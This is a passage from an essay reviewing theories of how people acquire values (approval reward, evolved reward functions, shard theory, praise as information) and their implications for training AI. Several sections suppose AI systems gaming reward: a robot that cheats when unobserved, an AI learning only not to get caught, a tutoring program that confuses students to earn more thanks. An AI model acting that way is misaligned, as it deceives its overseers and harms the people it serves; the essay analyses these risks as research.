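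Byrnes argues that the drive for approval is inborn by pointing to useful habits that people don't treat as moral. Wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are nearly always sensible, but nobody thinks it wicked to do otherwise, and people drop these habits as soon as they stop being useful. So usefulness alone doesn't turn a habit into a moral principle. Byrnes concludes that an inborn drive makes people take pride in norms that others admire. But the examples show only that other people's opinions have a special effect on us. A behaviourist such as Cadenas could agree, and add that this effect is learned in infancy.

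### How a reward function could evolve

If people are born with a drive for approval, that drive must have evolved. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto point out that reinforcement learning theory doesn't specify the source of rewards. Researchers have used simulations to study how natural selection could supply them.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether organisms could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Each of their simulated organisms inherited two neural networks. The action network chose what to do, and learning could improve it. The evaluation network judged how well things were going and stayed fixed for life. Evolution, rather than the researchers, determined what the organisms valued, as those with better evaluation networks left more descendants. Populations with both learning and evolution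 were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), asked which reward function evolution should favour. They defined the best one as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all reward functions r

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r in some environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over many lives and environments. The search for r* represents evolution. Within each life, the agent learns a value function from the r it was born with.

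In their first experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout its life, but the corners varied from one life to another. Fitness was the number of meals. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and grab the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000.

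The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. It gave −0.05 for most moments when the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box had just been opened. This small difference made the agent play with the boxes while they were empty, so it had already learned to reach and open them by the time the food arrived. It ate more meals than an agent with the best reward function that depended only on eating.

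In the second experiment, the agent had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and it couldn't see the worm until it got there. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The novelty reward is 0 for repeating an action after one step and 0.9 for repeating it after ten.

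In lives of 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. They wrongly expected food to reappear where they had found it before, and got stuck. Agents that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, and agents with it ate about 409. So animals may do better if they evolve to find something rewarding that only indirectly helps them survive.

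Singh and colleagues conclude that evolved rewards capture what is useful in most environments, while learning captures the details of a particular one. Approval fits this pattern because nearly every human child has depended on other people, but what those people approve of varies from place to place. Evolution could therefore have made approval rewarding, while children learned how to earn it.

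But neither simulation tests this directly. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, nobody could approve of the agent, and the researchers chose which features a reward function could respond to. Both teams also designed each learner's inborn standard to stay fixed for life. The results show that a fixed standard can evolve and work well, but not that it would work better than one that upbringing could change.

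Singh and colleagues also describe two reasons most psychologists came to see curiosity as inborn. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to connect exploring with food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without such a connection, unlike a conditioned reinforcer. Similar evidence about approval would considerably strengthen Byrnes's view.

### Who punishes first?

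People also punish others who break norms, and a reader pointed out that Approval Reward doesn't seem to explain how this began. Suppose a girl admires someone who values honesty. She can win his approval by being honest. But punishing a liar will impress him only if he takes it as a sign that she values honesty too, and he will do that only if he has already seen people punish what they disapprove of. Before anyone had done so, nobody would have had this reason to start. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they punish harmless ones, as when they mock each other's clothes.

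Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth makes Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy, gets angry and wants to punish her. Alice's anger doesn't involve a norm or a wish to impress anyone. In the second step, this happens often enough that everyone learns that people who consider something bad get angry with those who do it. Anger then becomes a way to show what one values. For example, a boy whose idol loves baggy jeans can now win approval by mocking someone in skinny ones.

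The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how the brain classifies people as friends or enemies, which he hasn't worked out in detail. Byrnes also concedes the original point in his reply, since the first punishments come from the enemy half of his circuit, not from Approval Reward.

A more general weakness of the theory is that it is very hard to test. Another reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along, and suggested some experiments. Byrnes answered that he could easily explain almost any result. He also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies. For now, the case for his theory is mainly that it explains many familiar facts with few assumptions.

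### What a machine would lack

An AI has no hypothalamus to supply its reward function. If engineers build a powerful AI mainly through reinforcement learning, they will write that function themselves, and Byrnes expects it to include neither Approval Reward nor Sympathy Reward unless they add them.

Byrnes doesn't think that rewarding good behaviour would have the same effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Because the reward depends only on what she sees, he expects the robot to want her to notice it following them, and to cheat when she can't tell, rather than to become proud of following them. Human Approval Reward also depends on a person's own thoughts, so it can make people uncomfortable about cheating even when they are alone.

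Byrnes makes a partial exception for language models, which learned so much from imitating people that they behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward. He takes no position on whether this would last in more powerful models, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.

Engineers couldn't simply copy the human drive either. Nobody knows exactly how it works in people, and a machine wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other humans. Byrnes considers making the machine see everyone as a friend, so that it never feels spite. It would then lack the anger that, in his account, starts norm enforcement, though he thinks it could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He hasn't decided whether engineers should build in a desire for approval, since in people it also leads to flattery, lying and fights over credit.

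## How much must be inherited before values can be learned

Some people hope to make an AI kind by raising it kindly, like a child. Byrnes doubts this would work, because a machine would lack the inborn drives that make a child respond to her upbringing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about advanced AI, made a broader version of this argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The name comes from a television episode that someone described to him. A starship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries out the lever that controls this power and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

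Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are like a lever attached to machinery inside the child. We notice the parents because they differ between families, and overlook the machinery because nearly every child has it.

### Fur coats and lizards

Yudkowsky compares picking up a culture to growing a thick coat only in cold weather, because both are conditional responses. An animal that grows its coat this way needs genes for growing a coat, for sensing cold and for connecting the two, while an animal that is always furry needs only the genes for the coat. A conditional response therefore takes more design than an unconditional one, and he argues that a machine without the inherited part of that response would gain nothing from good parents. He concludes that it would be easier to build a machine that is always nice than one that becomes nice if people treat it well.

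He is right about coats, because cold weather contains no information about how to grow one, but learning can be different. A reader of the essay pointed out that a program that can multiply any two numbers is probably simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. Similarly, it may take fewer genes to give a baby the ability to learn any language than a complete knowledge of Hungarian, since her parents can supply the words. How much a child must inherit therefore depends on how much she can get from her surroundings. From a frown alone, a girl learns only that something is wrong, but over her childhood she also hears explanations and stories, and sees how other people treat cats.

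Yudkowsky argues that culture depends on inherited machinery by imagining a lizard sent to college. The lizard would fail, but perhaps only because it is much worse at learning in general. His example of creole languages is better, because children who grow up hearing a jumble of simplified languages end up speaking a language with a full grammar that no adult taught them. He would need similar evidence about values, such as children who arrive at a standard that nobody around them holds. He mentions that many abused children grow up to be decent adults, but they may have learned decency from someone other than their abusers.

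He also says that the Soviet Union tried and failed to raise selfless workers through posters and childhood indoctrination. This was a poor experiment, because Soviet children also learned from their families and friends, who may have taught them something quite different.

Yudkowsky's claim that a kind upbringing would do nothing for a machine rests on the example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. Loving parents wouldn't change that AI's goal, but only because he assumes the goal is already fixed. The harder case is a learner whose goals don't exist until training forms them.

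Yudkowsky asks whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code for a sullen teenager. If they had to write everything by hand, it would be easier to build in niceness directly, as he concludes. But engineers often train systems to do things they couldn't write rules for, such as recognising apples in photographs, and niceness might be like that. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine must get some information from its surroundings. He thinks the hard part is designing how it responds to them, and training doesn't remove that problem.

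### Raising a chess program

Scott Viteri takes the opposite side in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He argues that once an AI is capable enough, its training matters more than its hardware, network design or learning rule. He reasons that minds that work well tend to be alike. For example, different networks that classify images accurately tend to develop similar detectors for curves. Values are made of concepts, so he expects them to become alike too. He thinks octopuses would have developed fairly human values by the time they invented modern AI, because they would have had to cooperate on a huge scale to build the computers.

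Viteri admits he hasn't shown that cooperation leads to human values, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips could also cooperate well. He also doesn't think AI is safe. He expects it to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it may one day regret having killed people when it was young.

Byrnes replied that a rock raised by a loving family just sits there. Viteri objected that he was talking about AIs, so Byrnes gave the example of a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years. It would have the same home and parents as a human child but learn only about chess.

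Byrnes also considered a program that learns to predict the next moment of a video, much as language models predict text. When its mother says "How are", it might finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It would say "I'm hungry" whenever it expected someone else to say so. It would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video.

Viteri answered that engineers could keep the model's observations separate from its own actions and could guide its development with fairly little intervention. By this point he and Byrnes agreed that someone must design how the machine learns from its upbringing, but disagreed about how much. Byrnes's examples show that some machines would get nothing from a human childhood, but not that a machine needs human drives to benefit from one.

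### The boy who stole a cookie

In an online conversation in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky about a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child might learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Alexander thought that most people learn at least some real dislike of stealing, and wondered whether an AI could learn it the same way.

Yudkowsky answered by repeating the fur coat example. He added that children inherit something like a list of parts, which the right experiences can assemble into a moral sense. If the list lacks the parts for a selfless Soviet worker, no upbringing can produce such a worker.

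Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old tries to steal a cookie and his parents punish him. He could conclude that he should never steal, or that he should steal only when nobody will notice. But he is so bad at judging this that he gets caught even when he feels safe. He settles on never stealing, and because he no longer tries, he doesn't find out when he has become clever enough to get away with it.

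Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn an arbitrary rule this way. A child taught never to press a red button, for example, might never discover that it is harmless if he presses a blue one too. But Yudkowsky thought stealing was different, because people have inborn equipment for dealing with cheats. His evidence was the Wason selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule is that a card with an even number on one side must be red on the other, but much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. The usual explanation is that people have an inborn ability to detect cheating.

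One reader of the conversation thought people might do better with the drinking rule simply because it already makes sense to them, and proposed a version about keeping one's hand off a hot stove, which involves no cheating. Another reader tried this on text-davinci-003, an early language model. It failed the standard puzzle ten times out of ten and solved the stove version nine times out of ten. This informal test shows that a learner without a cheat detector can produce a similar pattern. It doesn't show that people lack one, because the model learned from human writing and may have picked up a human habit.

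If Alexander is right about the cookie, it matters how clever a learner is when the punishments begin. The boy learns not to steal because he is clumsy at first and gets caught. An AI that could already tell when people were watching might learn from the same punishments only to avoid getting caught.

### How much fits in the genes

Yudkowsky also estimated how much of a person could be inborn. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, its chemical letters. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes (MB). He supposed 90% of this does nothing useful, and a tenth of the remaining 75 MB describes how to wire the brain. This leaves 7.5 MB, about as much as fifteen novels in plain text. For comparison, the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

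A reader asked how much depends on these numbers, since the percentages are guesses. For the main conclusion, very little does:

| Genes that describe the brain's wiring | Size | Synapses for each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the genome (Yudkowsky's guess) | 7.5 MB | about 1.7 million |
| 10% of the genome | 75 MB | about 170,000 |
| The whole genome | 750 MB | about 17,000 |

Even the whole genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so genes can only supply rules by which a brain grows and learns. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's views, similarly guesses that the inborn rules for reward would take thousands of lines of code, while a description of everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

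This favours learning, but it doesn't show that the missing detail comes from parents. A short rule can produce a large, intricate pattern without any teaching. And much of what people learn has nothing to do with values. Yudkowsky thinks the spinal cord alone probably holds more information than his 7.5 MB.

Alexander asked whether engineers could copy the inherited part by building a network with the brain's structure, then give it a child's experiences and get a child's dislike of stealing. Yudkowsky said no, arguing that evolution selected compact rules for growing a brain, whereas engineers use gradient descent, which makes many small corrections directly to the connections of a huge network. Alexander decided that he had confused evolution with childhood learning and dropped the question.

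Several readers thought he had given up too soon, because engineers could write the inherited rules into their program and then train it. One reader expected the 7.5 MB to contain learning rules, a network layout and a reward function, the kinds of things AI researchers already keep in ordinary code repositories.

I think the readers are right in principle, but nobody knows what the rules are. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can explain how genes build empathy. The rules could be short and still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

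A small reward function can have a large effect. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It learned complicated judgments about positions from these three numbers. If its programmers had swapped the 1 and the −1, it would have learned to lose. An optimist can reply that few mistakes are this drastic, and that many slightly different reward functions might lead to similar values. Nobody knows how closely engineers would have to copy the human reward function.

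### Finding a thought

Whatever their size, genes also have a problem that an engineer would have if she wanted to build an AI that values trees. Before training the AI, she can't write code that counts the trees it believes exist, because she doesn't know where in the network its idea of a tree will be or what form it will take.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes can't directly make the thought of cheating unpleasant. A child learns ideas such as death, cheating and high status in her cortex, which probably starts out with random connections, so genes can't specify a circuit that switches on whenever she thinks about one of them. Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because nerves from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. Turner accepts that a detector for cute faces could be inborn.

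If ideas end up in roughly the same place in most brains, a circuit could find them by location. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it. If such a circuit were what makes us care about others, people blind from birth should care less. This is a good argument against circuits that rely on location, but Turner admits that there could be other kinds. He first put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

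These odds seem too low to me. A critic objected that the parts of the brain that control fear and other bodily reactions evolved before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals. That may be why just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone could know that it extends to abstract ideas.

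Turner's argument counts against an inborn detector for dishonesty, but genes could still supply an unpleasant reaction that a child learns to connect with lying. Byrnes's account of the spider behind the sofa shows how such a connection might form.

### From juice to friendship

If genes supply only simple rewards, it is hard to see how people come to value friendship or honesty. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory as an explanation in 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

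*Shard Theory*, which compares the idea with findings from psychology, retells the example of a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, and his brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it, a process called credit assignment. At first he learns to grab a juice pouch in front of him. Later he learns to move to reach one, and then to work out where one might be when he can't see it. He now has a juice shard, which favours plans that end in juice. It competes with other shards, and which one wins depends on the situation.

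*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives a social example. When someone's friend smiles, the smile is rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship shard. The example assumes that smiles are already rewarding. They may be rewarding from birth, as Byrnes would expect, or have become so through association with milk and cuddles. In either case, shard theory could be right about how people come to value their friends.

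Turner's claim that a trained agent need not care about reward fits this picture. The baby was thinking about juice when the reward came, so the reward strengthened his interest in juice, not in reward. What happens if juice then stops being rewarding depends on how he learns. Turner's argument was about methods that adjust the policy directly. The simplest of these, called REINFORCE, uses the rule

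Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a|s)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, Δθ is the change in them, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. As before, α is the step size and r is the reward. If r drops to 0, so does Δθ, and the baby's habit of reaching for juice doesn't fade unless he is rewarded for doing something else in the same situation.

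But most practical methods subtract the reward the learner expected. If the baby expects 1 and gets 0, the rule uses −1 in place of r, and he becomes less likely to reach for juice. So shard theory alone gives us no reason to think learned values will outlast the rewards that created them.

Turner also argues that an intelligent agent could keep its values for a long time, because it can foresee how an experience would change it and avoid those that would weaken its values. A woman who loves her dog may refuse an addictive drug because she would care less about the dog afterwards. A robot that cares about tidying up would have the same kind of reason not to press its own reward button. But Turner thinks we seem to care somewhat about reward as well, since most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. Critics add that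 people often plan by predicting what will happen, and that a planner who can predict reward may well aim for it.

Some other critics of shard theory point out that many differences in people's values are partly heritable, though genes could produce these differences by affecting how people learn. *Shard Theory* finds that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out "top-down" influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular situations. For example, if a father explains that pulling a cat's tail hurts it, his daughter might immediately stop pulling the dog's tail too, although nobody has scolded her for that.

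### Machines that already know what honesty is

Yudkowsky's example of a lever without machinery was an old-fashioned AI program that stored the fact that an apple is a fruit and nothing else about apples. Large language models, by contrast, learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before engineers reward them for anything, and in the process they learn a great deal about apples, honesty and what people admire.

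This is probably the best evidence for Viteri's side. A general learning rule and a lot of human writing have produced concepts that nobody programmed in, so a machine can get a good deal from human culture without human genes. These concepts also make the problem of the trees easier, because engineers can ask a language model in words whether an answer is honest without knowing where the network represents honesty. They often make a reward model by adding a small part to a network that already has such concepts.

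A machine can understand kindness without being kind. A language model that can write letters as a kind person would can also write them as a swindler would, so the feedback it gets afterwards has to favour kindness.

Language models also learn about reward itself. Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents wouldn't mainly seek reward, and he expected that they wouldn't be thinking about it early in training. A robot that thinks only about rubbish when it is rewarded will become more interested in rubbish. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, tests and the people who grade them. In 2025 Turner wrote that he hadn't understood this at the time, and that RLHF may well strengthen thoughts about reward, though he thinks only experiments can settle this. If he is right, rewarding a model for an honest answer could make it more honest or only more eager to get a good grade, just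 as the boy with the cookie could learn not to steal or only not to get caught.

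## The view that praise and blame are information, not reward

A boy whose parents punish him for stealing a cookie may learn that stealing leads to punishment. He may also take the punishment as their way of telling him that stealing is wrong. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people learn from praise and blame mainly in the second way. On their account, praise works best when the learner treats it as a message about what he did rather than as a reward.

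This view was meant to explain three disappointments. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain children's moral learning with principles that worked for rats and pigeons, and most of them eventually moved on to other theories. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish each other for cooperating or cheating, but found few clear cases. Computer scientists let people train programs with rewards and punishments, and the programs often lost what they had learned or picked up unwanted habits. All three groups had assumed that learners respond to a scolding as they would to any other unpleasant experience, such as a bee sting.

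### A smile as a message

Suppose a father smiles whenever his daughter shares her toys. If the smile is a reward, the value she places on sharing will fade through extinction once he stops smiling. If the smile is a message, she learns from it directly that sharing has a high value. When he stops smiling, she gets no new message, so she has no reason to change her estimate.

Ho and colleagues call the second kind of learning "value feedback". They illustrate it with Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for this style at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way because he now finds it satisfying.

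Allen's case involves two changes. He has learned that short sentences are good, and he has come to enjoy them. The girl might undergo only the first change. She may learn from her father's smile that sharing leads to lasting friendships, which she already wants. She has then learned a prediction from her father rather than from experience, and Ho and colleagues accept that it will eventually fade if she never finds the benefit. If she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake, her reward function has changed, which they call "reward update".

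A message can also teach more than a reward can. In another of their examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair, and his mother scolds him. From the chair he could have climbed to the counter and reached a shiny object, which is a butcher's knife. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may realise that she objects to the whole plan, and leave the knife alone without ever touching it. If he only connects the scolding with whatever was nearby, he might learn to avoid the fridge instead.

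### Why a reward-seeking dog stays outside

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk up a path and go in at the door. She gives him 1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back, and the session ends when he goes in. These scores are clear as messages about what she wants. But a dog that wants as much reward as possible will keep stepping back and forth instead of going in, because each step back followed by a step forward earns him a net 0.5.

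When he is one step from the door, he can go in and earn 1, or he can step back, losing 0.5, and forward again, gaining 1. Stepping back and forth leaves him in the same place with 0.5 more, and he can still go in later. Each round adds another 0.5, so he keeps pacing. From three steps away, walking straight in earns 3. Walking up to the last step and then pacing for twenty rounds earns 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12 without going in.

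An impatient dog would behave better. If he discounts later reward by γ at each step, going in is worth 1, and pacing forever from the last step is worth

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This is about 2.1 at γ = 0.9, so he paces, and about 0.83 at γ = 0.8, so he goes in. Ho and colleagues report that people who trained programs by reward likewise succeeded only with programs that optimized only for immediate reward. Such programs can't learn much about plans.

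The owner could instead take away 1 for every step back, so that pacing earns nothing. This is easy on a straight path, but in a garden with many routes, her feedback would have to add up to zero around every possible loop. A computer can do this, but it would be hard for a person handing out treats.

### How people train virtual dogs

If people expected learners to collect rewards, they should avoid creating such loops, or at least remove them once a learner starts pacing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog had to reach a house two tiles up and two to the right without stepping on the four flowerbed tiles.

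In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take a single step. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would like various mixtures of these, such as two scoldings followed by three words of praise. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 had given responses that would make a dog enjoy going round at least one loop. A dog would have earned an average of 1.20 per trip around one such loop, which led along the path, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start.

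The responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so pacing earned even more reward. The researchers hadn't predicted this second pattern. They suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

People might stop rewarding each step once a dog knows the way. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, it walked the loop through the flowerbeds, and people still gave it total feedback of 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days in another version, the average was 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. So people praise a learner less once it performs well, although they still rewarded correct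 steps along the path.

The same year as *Social is special*, James MacGlashan and colleagues built a robot-learning algorithm, COACH, around the similar finding that people's feedback on an action depends on what the learner already does. COACH treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the learner's usual behaviour, so people don't need to keep praising what it has already mastered.

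In the last set of experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, one of which replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy with muddy feet. Some learners were programmed to maximise reward, and others to work out what the teacher wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the kind that worked out the teacher's wishes to finish the task. Reward-maximisers often paced outside the house, and people didn't cut their rewards in response. The programs that were best at maximising reward were generally the hardest to train.

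Simulated teachers could train every kind of learner, including reward-maximisers, by giving a large reward for reaching the goal and punishing steps backwards or into the flowerbeds, but people didn't teach that way.

These results are strong evidence about teachers, at least over a few minutes on a screen, but weaker evidence about learners, because no real child or dog took part. Ho and colleagues reason that children and dogs probably treat feedback as a message, since people manage to train them. But parents also explain, demonstrate and physically stop their children, so they might succeed even if their praise were badly designed.

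### Do learners hear the message?

Ho and colleagues describe older studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how learners react to praise from a teacher. When learners thought the teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they thought the teacher did know, this reversed. Presumably, a teacher who knows you well and congratulates you on an easy sum doesn't expect much of you. If praise were simply a reward, what the teacher knew shouldn't affect how learners took it.

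People also seem to expect those they punish to understand what the punishment is meant to communicate. In the experiments in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as one that did, provided that it communicated something.

Evidence about young children comes mostly from studies of imitation. In a 1995 study that Ho and colleagues cite, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail, then did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done. A child who can recognise a goal behind a failed action might also recognise one behind a frown, but researchers have rarely tested this.

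In a similar experiment, chimpanzees mostly reproduced the results of an action and paid less attention to how the other individual did it. Ho and colleagues think this is why animals seldom teach by reward and punishment, even though they learn well from both. Meerkats, for example, instead teach their young by bringing them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on. But animals may teach by reward more often than anyone has observed.

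Praise can't be only a message, though. If it were an arbitrary sign, like a red or green light, parents could just as easily scold children for doing well and smile at them for doing badly. Ho and colleagues find this unlikely, and accept that praise can mean "correct" partly because it is pleasant. An inborn or early liking for smiles may therefore be what lets children understand what praise means.

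### Working out what a teacher wants

The programs that people trained successfully used Bayesian inference, a method for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. They started with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind and asked how well each one explained her feedback:

P(π | h) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here π is a policy the teacher may want, and P(π) is how likely the learner initially thought it was that the teacher wanted π. The history h is everything that has happened so far, and f₁ is the feedback the teacher gave when the learner took action a₁ in situation s₁. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

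The girl who pulled the cat's tail could reason in the same way. When her father frowns, she thinks he objects either to her hurting the cat or to her touching it at all. She considers these equally likely, and the frown doesn't help her choose because both would explain it. The next day she strokes the cat gently and he smiles. Suppose the probability that he would smile is 0.9 if he only minds her hurting the cat, and 0.1 if he minds her touching it at all. She should now be 90% sure that he only minds her hurting it.

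What a learner infers from praise or blame depends on which possibilities she considers and how she thinks the teacher behaves. In the first version of the dog-training game, a program that considered all 2,592 possible policies learned faster than one that considered only 398. The second program treated each place as good, bad or neutral in itself, so at first it took praise on the path to mean the path was the goal.

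Silence is particularly easy to misread. Ho and colleagues treat it as no message, but Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found that some trainers use a lack of feedback to tell the learner something. Their algorithms therefore take the trainer's teaching strategy into account. A child may need to do the same if one parent goes quiet when satisfied and the other when angry.

### Learning how much other people matter

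A child can also learn values from how adults treat each other. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes moral learning as learning how much weight to give different people's welfare. Societies disagree about this. In some, people consider it corrupt to give your brother a job, while in others they would consider it very wrong to hire a stranger instead.

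For example, a child could infer such a weight from her aunt's choices. The aunt spends one hour helping a neighbour when this saves him three hours of work, but refuses when it would save him only two. If the aunt counts each of his hours as w of her own, then 3w is more than 1 and 2w is less than 1, so w is between a third and a half.

The child will see few such choices, and adults aren't consistent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore propose that she infers general principles, such as how much family, friends or strangers count, and uses what she learns about one person to interpret what she sees of others. She can then judge cases involving people she has never met, which she couldn't do by copying her aunt's actions one by one.

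At this point the girl knows what her aunt values, but she may not value it herself, just as a machine can understand kindness without being kind. Information alone doesn't make anyone care, and this is the main difficulty for any theory that treats praise and blame as information.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept this and add two motives. One is to bring your values closer to those of people you care about. The other is to make your general principles fit your feelings about particular people. For example, a girl who grew up caring little about foreigners may become close friends with one and resolve the conflict by caring more about foreigners in general.

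The second motive matters because the first mainly makes people's weights more alike. If everyone moves towards the people around them, nobody ends up giving strangers more weight than the most generous person already did. Friendship, stories or sympathy can push someone beyond that limit. This could explain how children arrive at a standard that nobody around them holds, and why attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within a generation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism, and call their models oversimplified in some respects.

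### Where the motive comes from

The wish to share the values of people you care about plays much the same role as attachment does in Minsky's theory. Byrnes would probably say it results from an inborn drive for approval. So the view that praise is information explains how a child finds out what her parents' standards are, but it still needs something like Minsky's or Byrnes's theory to explain why she adopts them.

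Ho and colleagues suggest why evolution might have supplied such a motive. If the healthiest adults a child knows enjoy avocados, she may benefit from learning to enjoy them too. Other people may also trust her more if they can see that she likes sharing and isn't doing it for gain. But a creature that could freely rewrite its rewards might come to enjoy things that kill it, so it would need a safeguard like Minsky's gate. This argument, like Minsky's for the gate, shows only that the mechanism would be useful.

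We can test whether a child has at least taken a frown as information. Suppose the girl learns that her father frowned because he had a headache, and hadn't noticed the cat. If she took the frown as a message, she should change her mind straight away. If it worked on her as a punishment, she may go on feeling uneasy near the cat for some time. If her father dies, the effect of the punishments should fade because they have ended, but she should still believe what he told her, since his death doesn't make it any less true.

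### Misreading a rating

Engineers can build the missing motive into a machine. Loftin and colleagues' program infers what the trainer is trying to teach and does that. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the model of children's moral learning to self-driving cars, which would learn from people's moral judgments and generalise to new cases.

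RLHF only partly treats feedback as information. The reward model infers a general standard from many judgments, but the system is still trained to maximise that model's predictions as reward. If Ho and colleagues are right about how people give feedback, this is risky wherever a rating was meant only as a comment on progress.

Suppose a student thanks a tutoring program after each useful hint, and its designers count every thanks as a reward. The program could get more reward by splitting one explanation into ten hints than by answering the question, and even more by confusing her a little so that it can help her again. She might also get used to good answers and stop thanking the program for them. If it counted her silence as 0, it would learn to treat good answers as worthless, even though she meant only that it should carry on.

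## Whether experience can create new rewards, and whether they last

A father's frown can become bad in itself for his daughter only if experience can change what she finds rewarding. Cadenas thinks that children come to value approval for its own sake, and Ho and colleagues allow for something similar. Byrnes thinks that the rules behind our rewards are inborn and that upbringing doesn't change them. Experimenters can test this by teaching an animal to like or dislike something, then removing whatever made it good or bad. If the animal stops caring about the thing, it had only learned to predict what came with it. If the animal still likes or dislikes it, it may have acquired a new reward, or it may not have noticed the change yet.

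### Tokens and extinction

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe found that chimpanzees would work for tokens that they could exchange for food. The chimpanzees may have cared only about the food, so the important test is whether they would keep working for tokens after the exchange stopped. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence on conditioned reinforcers in general and reports that they fade through extinction, which means they lose their effect when they no longer lead to the original reward.

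Rigoli finds at best modest experimental support for Skinner's idea that approval is especially powerful because it leads to many different rewards.

Extinction doesn't always erase what an animal has learned. An animal that has stopped responding to a signal in one cage may respond again in a different cage, or in the same cage some time later. Rigoli suggests that learned rewards might also still have value outside the place where they lost it, though researchers haven't tested this properly. Even if they do, the animal may have learned only that food doesn't come in the first cage, and still expect it in others. Similarly, a boy who learns that his teacher's praise never leads to anything may still expect his grandmother's praise to.

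### Spoiling the sugar

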